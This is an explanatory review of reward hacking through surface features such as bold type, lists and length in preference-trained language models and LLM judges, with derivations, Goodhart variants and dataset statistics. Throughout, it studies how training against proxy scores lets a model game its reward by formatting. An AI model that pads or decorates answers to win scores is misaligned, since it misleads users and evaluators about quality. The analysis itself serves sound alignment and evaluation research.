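# Reward hacking through superficial features: separating format from content in alignment and evaluation

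## Preference training, rankings, and the difference between format and content

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to a request, called a prompt. Developers train and compare these models partly with scores that stand in for the quality of an answer. A score can be a person's vote, another language model's verdict, or a number from a model that predicts such verdicts. These scores also depend on how an answer looks. Length, bold type, lists, emojis and tone can raise them, so training for a higher score can produce more of these features instead of better answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality does not.

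In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rank answers to a trigonometry problem about the length of a 60-metre building's shadow when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Answer A explains the tangent, labels the sides of the triangle, and divides 60 by 0.404 to get about 148.51 metres. Answer B uses the same method with more formal notation and gets the same result. GPT-4 ranked B above A. When the researchers added bold type to A without changing its wording, GPT-4 ranked A above B.

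They present this as a case of weaker content ranking higher because of its formatting. That seems a little strong, since both solutions are correct and much of what they credit to B is itself presentation (equations in typesetting code, formal symbols). The example does isolate the effect of bold type, though, because A's rank changed while its words stayed the same. The answers in their other example differ more in content. The question is who will speak the last word at the end of the world. Answer B draws on religious, literary and philosophical sources, while A invents scenarios, including one in which a scientist says "Oops". GPT-4 again ranked B higher until bold type and a list were added to A. Two hand-picked cases show that such reversals happen, but not how often.

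### How preference training works

The standard recipe, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, starts from comparisons. A labeller sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. The record is a preference pair: a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. To turn such choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability of a choice:

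P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction.

A reward model supplies the scores. Engineers take a language model, attach a small output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and an answer, and adjust the parameters until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. In practice they minimise the average, over all pairs, of

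−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

A pair adds little to this loss when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one, and a lot when it scores lower. The loss depends on which answer the labeller chose, but not on why. Suppose the data contain many pairs with equal content in which only one answer uses bold, and labellers picked the bold one 60 per cent of the time. On those pairs, the loss is lowest when bold type adds log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, to an answer's score.

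The next step trains the language model against these scores. In this setting researchers call it the policy and write it π(y | x), the probability of each possible answer to a prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward over prompts and the policy's own answers. In the second, π₀ is the starting model, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy shifts towards answers that the starting model seldom gave. The constant β sets how strongly this shift is penalised. Developers include the KL penalty because the reward model is only a proxy, and its scores become less reliable on text unlike what the labellers compared.

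Lambert derives the exact solution to this problem, a policy that multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.1, the bold bonus of 0.41 leads this ideal policy to multiply the odds of a bold answer against the same answer without bold by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the starting model used the bold version one time in ten, the ideal policy uses it more than 85 per cent of the time. Real training runs stop short of the ideal, but the calculation shows how a mild preference among labellers can become a fixed habit in a model despite the penalty.

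Best-of-n sampling exploits the same scores without any training. A developer samples n answers from a fixed model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. On the shadow problem, most samples from a competent model would reach 148.5 metres, so the choice among them would depend on whatever else affects the score.

Several algorithms pursue the training objective itself:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and makes those that beat a learned forecast of the reward more probable, with a limit on the incentive to move far in one update.
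- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the forecast. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and measures each reward against the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly, so that the chosen answer in each pair gains probability relative to the rejected one. Offline DPO works through a fixed set of pairs, while online DPO samples fresh answers from the current policy, has a reward model or judge label them, and repeats.

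In the training recipes that Lambert documents up to 2026, preference training is one stage among several, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems, such as mathematics, whose answers a program can check. The final training stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, combined checkable problems with preference reward models. When a program checks only the final number, bold type has little chance of raising the reward. Open-ended requests have no such checker, so training on them still relies on the preference score.

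### Judges and leaderboards

Human comparisons cost money, so developers often prompt a language model to grade answers or pick the better of two. Such an LLM judge can rank finished models and label the pairs that train new ones, so any bias it has can affect both. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early test of chat models. It includes the line "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." The judge must also consider depth and level of detail, but detail usually takes words, so the two instructions conflict.

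AlpacaEval, a widely used leaderboard, uses a judge of this kind. GPT-4 compares each model's answers to 805 prompts with answers from GPT-4. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two models and vote. The Bradley–Terry formula can turn such votes into a ranking by giving each model one strength, rather than giving each answer a score. That strength reflects everything that wins votes, including the model's formatting habits.

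The two kinds of leaderboard can give different results. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to the same book, Lambert recalls that preference training brought large gains on AlpacaEval and similar automatic tests without proportional gains on Arena, which he considers harder to game. Around 2023 and 2024, papers reported small models that beat GPT-4 on these automatic tests, but few people went on to use those models.

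### What counts as format

Format is how an answer presents its material through length, markdown (the plain-text codes behind headings, bold type and lists), emojis and tone, as far as these can change while the claims stay the same. Content is the answer's claims, its reasoning and how well it fits the request. A superficial feature is an easily produced property that a score rewards beyond its worth to the user. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe much the same idea as a spurious reward, which follows easily identified patterns that do not represent the quality of the response. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) consider exploiting such features the most common form of reward hacking.

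Format and superficial features overlap without coinciding. A heading that helps the reader find a paragraph is format, and a score may reward it fairly. An irrelevant citation that earns points is superficial, though it adds a claim. (The phrase "format bias" also has an unrelated use. Long and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, mean by it that a model performs a task better or worse depending on the output format the prompt demands.)

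Length is the hardest case because extra words only sometimes add information. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the prompt asks for the category of a news headline about a Banksy exhibit. One answer is "Arts & Culture", and the preferred answer gives the same category and then repeats the headline. The extra words add nothing about the category, so here length is format. Lambert gives a less clear-cut example, with two answers to the question of what reinforcement learning from human feedback is, from the same model family before and after preference training. The later answer is longer, with numbered points and bold labels. Lambert describes the information as similar, and it mostly is, but the later answer also covers inverse reinforcement learning and the danger that someone corrupts the feedback, which the earlier one omits. A correction that penalized every additional word would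 also penalize this added content.

The numbers in a list carry content when the items form a procedure. In instructions for changing a fuse, they show that the power goes off before the cover comes off, whereas numbering five countries that start with S adds no information about the countries. A writer can give the same order in prose with "first" and "then", so the choice between list and prose is still one of format, though the list may be easier to follow while changing the fuse. Because format can be useful, the definition of a superficial feature refers to reward beyond the feature's worth and does not condemn the feature itself.

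Links are mostly content. A link is a claim that a particular page exists and bears on the point, which the reader can check; only its appearance on the screen is format. The link example in Zhang and colleagues' paper shows how hard it is to separate the two. The prompt asks for sentences from reliable publications that contain an exact phrase. The preferred answer supplies two quotations attributed to The Guardian and Forbes, while the other declines on copyright grounds. A judge may have chosen the first for reasons unrelated to links. The emoji example has a similar flaw. The prompt asks for a casual Twitter biography for an architect named Jane, and the answer without an emoji also leaves out her name.

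Some features of tone, such as cheerfulness, politeness and exclamation marks, usually leave an answer's claims unchanged. Opening with "Sure!", for example, adds no claim about the length of a shadow. But when expressed confidence reports how likely the answer is to be right, changing it changes a claim. "The shadow may be around 148.5 metres long" differs in content from "The shadow is 148.5 metres long" because it gives the reader reason to rely on the figure less.

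Lambert objects to dismissing preference training as "just style". He argues that style is intertwined with what the information is, and notes that retelling known material well can produce a bestselling book. The hard cases partly support him, because bold type, lists and length can't be classed as format in every answer. But a particular edit to a particular answer can be classed as a format change if the claims, the reasoning and the fit to the request survive it. The bold type in the shadow answer easily meets that test, but a rewrite that halves a long explanation may well change more than format.

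### Three claims under one name

Writers who report a "format bias" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that preferred answers contain more of some feature than rejected ones. Counting is enough to establish this association. In a set of votes from Arena, Zhang and colleagues found bold type in 7.6 per cent of preferred answers and 4.5 per cent of the others. This gap could appear even if no voter cared about bold, because stronger models might use more of it and win on content. Similarly, the biography with the emoji might have won because it included Jane's name.

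A second, causal claim is that adding the feature changes the verdict. This is format bias in the strict sense, a tendency to score an answer higher for its format when the content is equal. Testing for it requires a paired edit, which compares two versions of one answer that differ only in the feature. The plain and bold versions of the shadow answer form such a pair, and Zhang and colleagues built 200 pairs for each of several features by removing the feature from answers that had it. They expect an unbiased judge to favour the version with the feature about half the time, but GPT-4 Turbo favoured bold in roughly nine cases out of ten. This shows a consistent preference but not necessarily a strong one, because even a slight preference can decide nearly every comparison when the answers are otherwise the same. To measure its strength, one has to test how large a difference in content the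 feature can outweigh.

The strongest claim is that the change exceeds users' real interest in the feature. The fifty-per-cent standard is doubtful here, because if bold type helps people find the result of a calculation, a fair judge should prefer the bold version of an otherwise identical answer more than half the time, perhaps much more. Showing excess requires a measure independent of the judge's verdicts, such as whether readers find what they need sooner, make fewer mistakes, or stand by their choice after checking the answer. Votes alone are unreliable because, as Lambert notes, longer answers can feel more thorough and trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly. But votes can still reflect real usefulness. Lambert cites Starling Beta, a March 2024 model whose answers grew longer in preference training and which rose ten places on Arena, and he thinks the additional length did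 help the raters.

Zhang and colleagues add that even a format preference people really hold can cause trouble once training amplifies it. A labeller who liked bold type in some answers has not asked for it in every answer. The shadow example comes closer than an ordinary paired edit to showing that the preference for bold type is excessive, because the bold type reversed GPT-4's own preference for B. But it doesn't measure how much the bold type would help a student who wants to know the length of a shadow.

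## Why optimisers exploit surface features in theory

Suppose a reward model adds something to an answer's score for bold type, whether or not the bold type helps anyone. Its score then has three parts:

r(x, y) = c(x, y) + b · f(x, y) + ε(x, y)

Here c is the value of the content, f is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, b is the bonus for the feature, and ε is the reward model's remaining error. Part of b may be deserved, so only the excess is an error.

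### How a bonus changes the policy

The ideal policy under the KL penalty, used earlier for the bold bonus, is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all answers. The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. With this in place of r, the objective for one prompt (average reward minus the penalty) becomes

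β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two policies agree, so the best policy is π*.

A bonus of b for a feature multiplies the odds of an answer with that feature, relative to the same answer without it, by e^(b/β), because the exponential of a sum is a product. Suppose β = 0.5, and bold type and a correct solution each add 1 to the score. In the starting model's answers to a hard problem, bold type appears in 30 per cent and a correct solution in 2 per cent. The odds of each grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, so bold type rises to 76 per cent and correct solutions to 13 per cent.

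So an equal reward raises the share of bold answers by 46 percentage points and the share of correct answers by 11, because the KL penalty differs. Making every answer bold would raise the average reward by 0.7 at a penalty of β log(1/0.3), about 0.6. Making every answer correct would raise it by 0.98, but at a penalty of almost 2. Features that are already common incur a smaller penalty, so they increase first. Rare ones can follow if the penalty is weaker. At β = 0.1, more than 99 per cent of answers would be correct. But if the starting model never solves the problem, no bonus will help, because the bonus only multiplies the starting probability, which is zero. Zhang and colleagues argue informally that format is easier to manipulate than quality is to improve, and Wang and colleagues say much the same of superficial features and better reasoning. The calculation gives "easier" one exact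 meaning, a smaller KL penalty, but leaves out how hard each behaviour is for a real network to learn.

Best-of-n sampling can crowd out correct answers in favour of bold ones. Suppose the sampler draws 16 answers, each with a 30 per cent chance of using bold type and a 2 per cent chance of being correct. Selecting only for bold type would return a bold answer 99.7 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁶), and selecting only for correctness would return a correct one 28 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁶). If each property adds 1 to the reward and ties are broken at random, the shares are about 96 and 13 per cent, so the bonus for bold type roughly halves the share of correct answers. Under the KL penalty, the ideal policy's share of correct answers would be 13 per cent with or without that bonus.

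All of this assumes that bold type is equally common among correct and incorrect answers and that the two bonuses add up. The ideal policy at β = 0.5 would reach 28 per cent correct if every correct solution in the starting model used bold, and 5 per cent if none did. If none did and the score also did not depend on correctness, the share of correct solutions would fall from 2 per cent to 0.7.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the general condition. The paper studies agreement with a user's mistaken beliefs, but its proof covers any bounded property of an answer. Training to the ideal policy makes a yes-or-no feature more common exactly when the starting model's average of e^(r/β) is higher among answers with the feature than among those without it. Under weak pressure, this reduces to a comparison of average rewards, and the shift is proportional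 to p(1 − p), where p is the feature's starting share. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.21 for the bold type above and about 0.02 for the correct solution. Under strong pressure, a few very high-scoring answers can dominate the average and even reverse the direction of the shift. Best-of-n follows a similar rule, with an answer's rank among possible rewards replacing the exponential.

Real training only approximates π*. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a 2026 audit framework, traces a rater's bias through the same two steps of reward fitting and optimisation, but leaves the size of the effect in actual systems still to be measured.

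### Goodhart's law in four variants

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, each with a counterpart in format.

- Regressional: a proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing by the proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Among answers with very high scores, an unusually large share will owe part of the score to a format bonus.
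- Extremal: optimisation reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Longer answers may be better throughout the preference data, and a reward model may extend the trend to lengths at which nobody benefits.
- Causal: proxy and goal go together for some other reason, so changing the proxy leaves the goal where it was. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
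- Adversarial: someone with a different goal exploits the measure. A developer who adds lists to climb a leaderboard would be a case of this.

Both length examples come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which also reports that some optimised policies in other experiments wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

The variants differ in how much harm they can do. If quality X follows a normal distribution and the proxy adds independent normal noise Z, each additional point of proxy score adds Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of quality on average. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. The fraction is never negative, so this noise wastes effort but doesn't make answers worse. Gao and colleagues therefore argue that a fall in quality must have another cause, and they suspect the extremal variant.

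Noise with a different distribution can also cause harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. Long tails favour what they call a strong Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation harms the goal. Under the weak law, further optimisation is useless but not harmful. A bonus for every additional word may have a long tail, because answers can keep growing, whereas a fixed bonus for using bold does not.

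### Which proxies are safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a formal test. Write J(π) for a policy's expected reward. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In words, some move that improves the proxy makes true quality worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

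A small example shows how demanding it is to require that a proxy never reverse the true order of policies. Suppose a correct plain answer has true value 1, and a wrong answer has true value 0 with or without bold. The proxy assigns the same values, except that it gives the bold wrong answer 0.4. Among policies that always give the same answer, the proxy never reverses the true order, and its only error is to rank one wrong answer above another. But a policy can also vary its answers. One that gives the correct answer 30 per cent of the time and the plain wrong answer otherwise has a true value of 0.3 and a proxy score of 0.3. The proxy ranks it below a policy that always gives the bold wrong answer, which scores 0.4 but has a true value of 0.

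Skalse and colleagues prove that if all probabilistic policies are available and neither the proxy nor the true reward is constant, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. The result still holds when the policies are restricted to those that score close to the proxy's maximum, or to those that are nearly deterministic. A finite set of policies, however, always allows some unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. In one of their examples, a robot cleans three rooms worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and a proxy that counts each room as 1 never reverses the true ranking. If the last room is worth 3 instead, the proxy ranks cleaning the other two, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning that one.

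The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and concerns whether hacking is possible. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, since an optimiser may never find a pair of policies where moving from one to the other raises proxy reward but lowers true reward. In another respect, the definition is too narrow for format. If a policy gains proxy reward by putting bold type into every answer and leaves quality unchanged, this does not count as hacking, because true reward has not fallen. A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reproduces, requires the proxy to correlate with true reward under a reference policy, and calls the proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than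 the reference policy. This is closer to what a developer fears, but it also excludes changes that are useless without being harmful.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses proxies that reward only some of the attributes people care about. In its model, more of each attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because lowering it frees resources for a rewarded one. People's utility eventually falls without limit if two further conditions hold: the omitted attributes can fall far enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. In the paper's example, a recommendation system is rewarded for advertising revenue and engagement quality but not for diversity or community well-being, and total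 utility rises at first and then drops.

Length fits these premises fairly well, since padding uses up the reader's time and a score that ignores time doesn't penalise this. Bold type fits them badly because it barely reduces accuracy. A reward model also takes the whole answer as input, so it is more likely to undervalue a property than to omit it. The theoretical model also offers two remedies. If the optimiser has to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, gains in a suitably defined proxy are gains in utility. Revising the proxy at intervals can also work if the optimiser wastes no resources and doesn't move too fast between revisions.

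### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of overoptimisation in 2022, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score as the policies moved away from the starting model.

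The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves were

best-of-n: R = d(α − γd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − γ log d)

where α and γ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2γ) and comes back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose its form from samples of up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more labels reduced the damage. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise much more.

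In these experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. Training stopped at a shorter distance from the initial policy, but the gold score at any given distance was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, but later theory gives a reason to expect something similar. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) considers a dataset that covers the best option well but contains only one comparison for a poor option. With rewards between 0 and 1, the worse of two options has at least a 27 per cent chance of winning a comparison. In this setting, DPO and two related methods have a probability of about 10 per cent or more of ending up more than 0.15 short of the best available policy, whatever the strength of the penalty or the size of the dataset. The failure comes from the error term ε where data are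 sparse. An unusual layout that won its only comparison by luck could be favoured in the same way.

The main limitation of the 2022 curves for studying format is their reliance on a gold model. They measure how far a proxy departs from another reward model, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that any mismatch between the labels and what people want lies outside their set-up. If the gold model scores long answers too highly, a policy that writes longer ones will seem to improve. The fall in the curves therefore doesn't measure format bias, and a rise could even hide it. Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically and advised caution in extrapolating. That caution is more important now that Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey lists manipulation of judges among the known forms of reward hacking.

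### What preference data cannot identify

A reward model may learn a format bonus even if no labeller cares about format. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a toy example from vision. A small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind but was reduced to guessing when the shapes swapped corners, because it had learned location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all separate the training pictures, so testing a network on more pictures of the same kind cannot reveal which of them it uses.

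A shortcut is a rule that works on data like the training data but fails elsewhere. Standard training encourages shortcuts because the usual loss puts little pressure on a network to learn more once a simple predictor works. The evidence for this comes mostly from image recognition, so it makes format shortcuts in reward models plausible without showing that they exist. But developers commonly test a reward model on held-out pairs from its own dataset, and a model that relied on a format shortcut would still do well on those pairs.

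Suppose that in every recorded pair the chosen answer is correct and bold, while the rejected one is wrong and plain. One reward model gives 1 point for correctness and none for bold. Another gives 1 point for bold and none for correctness. A third gives half a point for each. All three score the chosen answer 1 point higher in every pair, so they assign the same probabilities to the labels and have the same loss. More pairs of this kind would not distinguish the models, even though they give a bold wrong answer scores of 0, 1 and 0.5 respectively.

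*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives conditions that are sufficient, though not always necessary, for recovering the effect of each property of an answer from observed choices. Every combination of properties must have some chance of appearing, including correct answers in plain text and incorrect ones with bold text. This condition is called latent positivity. There must also be no hidden factor that affects both which answers people see and which they prefer, and the listed properties must include everything that matters to the choice.

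Strong correlation between two properties of an answer does harm well before it becomes perfect. Using UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored answers, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated labels from a known rule that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. As they raised the correlation between the two scores in the training data from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent. On pairs where the correlation was negative, it fell from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent. In the full dataset the two scores correlate at 0.63. The loss is statistical, and unlimited data would in principle remove it. Truthfulness and instruction-following are not matters of format, but the same difficulty arises for length wherever thorough answers are mostly long.

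More data of the usual kind may not be enough in practice. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports simulated control tasks in which learned rewards predicted held-out preferences well but led to poor behaviour once a policy optimised them, even with larger datasets. One exception was a simulated runner whose true reward depended on little more than its speed, where the problem appeared mainly with the smallest dataset.

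Labellers can also be the reason a surface feature goes along with higher ratings. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) allows that length and quality may share a common cause, and that annotators may simply prefer longer text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add the case of people who write their own prompts and then judge the answers, as visitors to Arena do. If people who ask for instructions also like lists, a reward model without information about the user may score lists higher in general.

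Even a reward model that ranks every recorded pair correctly leaves the trained policy undetermined. Adding a constant to all scores for one prompt changes nothing, because Z(x) absorbs it. Doubling all scores, however, is equivalent to halving β, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out. In the worked example it would take bold type from 76 to 96 per cent without altering a single ranking. (They also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can fail to show that a correction has moved a bias to another feature.)

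Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that changing the reward model's design has limited benefit, and they call for data in which researchers deliberately vary the properties. A paired edit varies format in this way, providing the combination of format and content that ordinary data lack.

### Formats that people really like

One might object that rewarding a format people really like is not an error in the proxy. If readers prefer lists, and the reward model has learned how strong that preference is, then all of b is justified and a policy that writes more lists is better.

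Zhang and colleagues reply that training can amplify even a real preference well beyond its original extent, because the common algorithms repeatedly sample answers from the current policy and score them with the reward model. This reply seems incomplete insofar as training is meant to amplify what the reward model favours. If the reward model scores lists correctly in every case, a higher reward means a better answer, however far training goes.

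Optimising a reward that is coarser than readers' preferences can put a surface feature in the wrong answers. Suppose a list is worth 1 to readers of step-by-step instructions and −0.2 to readers of anything else, and that the two kinds of prompt are equally common. Labellers comparing answers with equal content will choose the list about 59 per cent of the time. A reward model that ignores the kind of prompt will fit a bonus of 0.37 for lists, which accurately reflects labellers' overall preference. If 30 per cent of answers contain lists before training and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.5, the trained policy will use lists in 47 per cent of answers to both kinds of prompt. The correct rewards would have led to 76 per cent for instructions and 22 per cent for other prompts. Training therefore produces too few lists for instructions and increases their share elsewhere, when it should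 have reduced it.

Differences between people have the same effect. If labellers choose bold type 60 per cent of the time, the reward model learns the same bonus whether all of them like it slightly or four in ten dislike it. The amount of bold type matters too. A preference for one bold phrase over none is weak evidence that labellers would prefer thirty, and a reward model that extends the trend makes the extremal error described above. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give conciseness as an example of a property whose best level depends on the task, since summaries should be more concise than creative writing.

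Repeated sampling makes these errors more serious because it produces answers outside the range that labellers compared, and the same reward model still scores them. New human labels could correct the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining it k times during optimisation adds γ · d · log k to the final gold score. The objection therefore holds for a reward that matches what readers want across prompts, people and amounts of a format. Zhang and colleagues later measured a format becoming more common in training, but refuting the objection would also require evidence of where readers wanted the format and how much of it they wanted.

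## Format in preference data and in released models

The simplest way to look for a format preference is to count features in preferred and rejected answers, as Zhang and colleagues did for four datasets. RLHFlow-Preference pools 700,000 pairs from many open datasets, and developers have trained strong open reward models on it. The Arena dataset contains about 50,000 votes by the site's visitors. The AlpacaEval dataset contains about 170,000 verdicts by GPT-4 on answers from 258 models. GPT-4 also labelled UltraFeedback, but it graded instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, and the answer with the higher average grade counted as better.

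The first figure in each cell below is for preferred answers and the second for rejected ones. Length is the average number of words. The other rows give the percentage of answers that contain the feature.

| Feature | RLHFlow (mixed labels) | Arena (human votes) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4, by aspect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 167 / 140 | 192 / 160 | 325 / 239 | 198 / 175 |
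| Bold | 2.4 / 1.7 | 7.6 / 4.5 | 42.8 / 16.8 | 3.2 / 2.6 |
| List | 15.0 / 10.8 | 38.8 / 31.7 | 61.7 / 50.0 | 34.5 / 27.9 |
| Exclamation mark | 15.4 / 15.9 | 18.5 / 15.8 | 23.3 / 21.8 | 22.5 / 24.0 |
| Emoji | 0.49 / 0.61 | 0.73 / 0.62 | 1.99 / 1.40 | 1.08 / 1.00 |
| Link | 2.15 / 1.89 | 1.20 / 1.08 | 1.58 / 1.32 | 3.17 / 2.32 |
| Affirmative phrase | 5.6 / 5.2 | 7.3 / 6.5 | 10.1 / 9.1 | 10.9 / 11.7 |

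Preferred answers are longer and use bold type and lists more often in all four datasets. They are 20 per cent longer in the human votes and 36 per cent longer in GPT-4's AlpacaEval verdicts. The widest formatting gap is for bold type on AlpacaEval. The figures for bold type give only a minimum for how often bold answers beat plain ones, because both answers in a pair may use bold. Among pairs in which only one answer used bold, that answer won at least 72 per cent of the time on AlpacaEval (42.8 out of 42.8 + 16.8) and at least 63 per cent of the time on Arena.

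Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 typically favors length, bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone more strongly than humans do, and that it also favors emojis and links, which humans do not. Their figures support this only in part. The gap for exclamation marks is wider in the human votes than on AlpacaEval. Emojis and links are also slightly more common in the answers that people preferred, but the difference is about 55 answers with emojis and 60 with links in nearly 50,000 pairs, too few to show much either way.

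People and GPT-4 also judged different answers to different prompts, which makes their preferences harder to compare. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4's own answers, with their formatting, count as preferred whenever they beat a rival's. The 43 per cent for bold may therefore reflect how GPT-4 writes as well as how it judges.

In UltraFeedback the gaps for length and bold type are smaller, and exclamation marks and affirmative phrases are slightly more common in the rejected answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest grading by aspect may explain this. That seems plausible, but the gap for lists is nearly as wide as in the human votes, and the relative gap for links is the largest of the four datasets. Bold type is also rare in UltraFeedback's answers, at about 3 per cent against 30 per cent on AlpacaEval, so GPT-4 had few chances to reward it.

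### What the counts may reflect

Length could account for many of the other gaps, since a longer answer has more room for a list or an exclamation mark. Suppose a feature appears at a constant rate per word. If a share p of answers contain it, making all the answers k times as long raises the share to 1 − (1 − p)^k. On Arena, 15.8 per cent of rejected answers contain exclamation marks, and the formula predicts 18.6 per cent for preferred answers, close to the actual 18.5. For lists on AlpacaEval, it predicts a rise from 50 to 61 per cent, and the actual figure is 61.7. Bold type is the exception, appearing more often in preferred answers than the formula predicts. The prediction for AlpacaEval is 22 per cent, about half of what Zhang and colleagues found, and the prediction for Arena is 5.4 per cent, compared with an actual 7.6.

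A constant rate is a crude assumption, and format may instead affect length, because turning prose into a list can lengthen it. Still, the calculation suggests that the table's rows are not seven independent pieces of evidence.

Longer answers may win because they have more content. Suppose that a strong model's answers average 216 words and a weak model's 136, and that the strong model wins 70 per cent of votes on content alone. The preferred answers then average 192 words (0.7 × 216 + 0.3 × 136) and the rejected ones 160. These averages match the Arena data, even though no voter in the example cares about length. Confounding can also hide a preference for length. If weak models wrote the longer answers, preferred and rejected answers might have the same average length even though voters liked longer ones.

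*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that reward models can favour longer answers much more strongly than the preference data they are trained on. It covered three datasets: human labels on answers to open questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and automatically generated preferences between dialogue answers (RLCD). All three slightly favoured longer answers, but the scores of the reward models trained on them had correlations with length of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67.

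They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model against each reward model with PPO. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. When they compared answers of similar length in this way, only 2 per cent of the gain remained on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD, and 53 per cent on Stack Exchange, where the starting model already wrote answers close to the length limit.

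Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting WebGPT model to the starting model 56 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for the model trained on the learned reward. On RLCD, the figures were 64 per cent for the length-only reward and 63 per cent for the learned reward.

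Another comparison in the same experiment suggests that length alone does not explain the judges' preferences. The model trained for length on WebGPT wrote only 118 tokens on average. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens but won just 48 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to write longer answers. If so, rewarding length alone improved the content a little.

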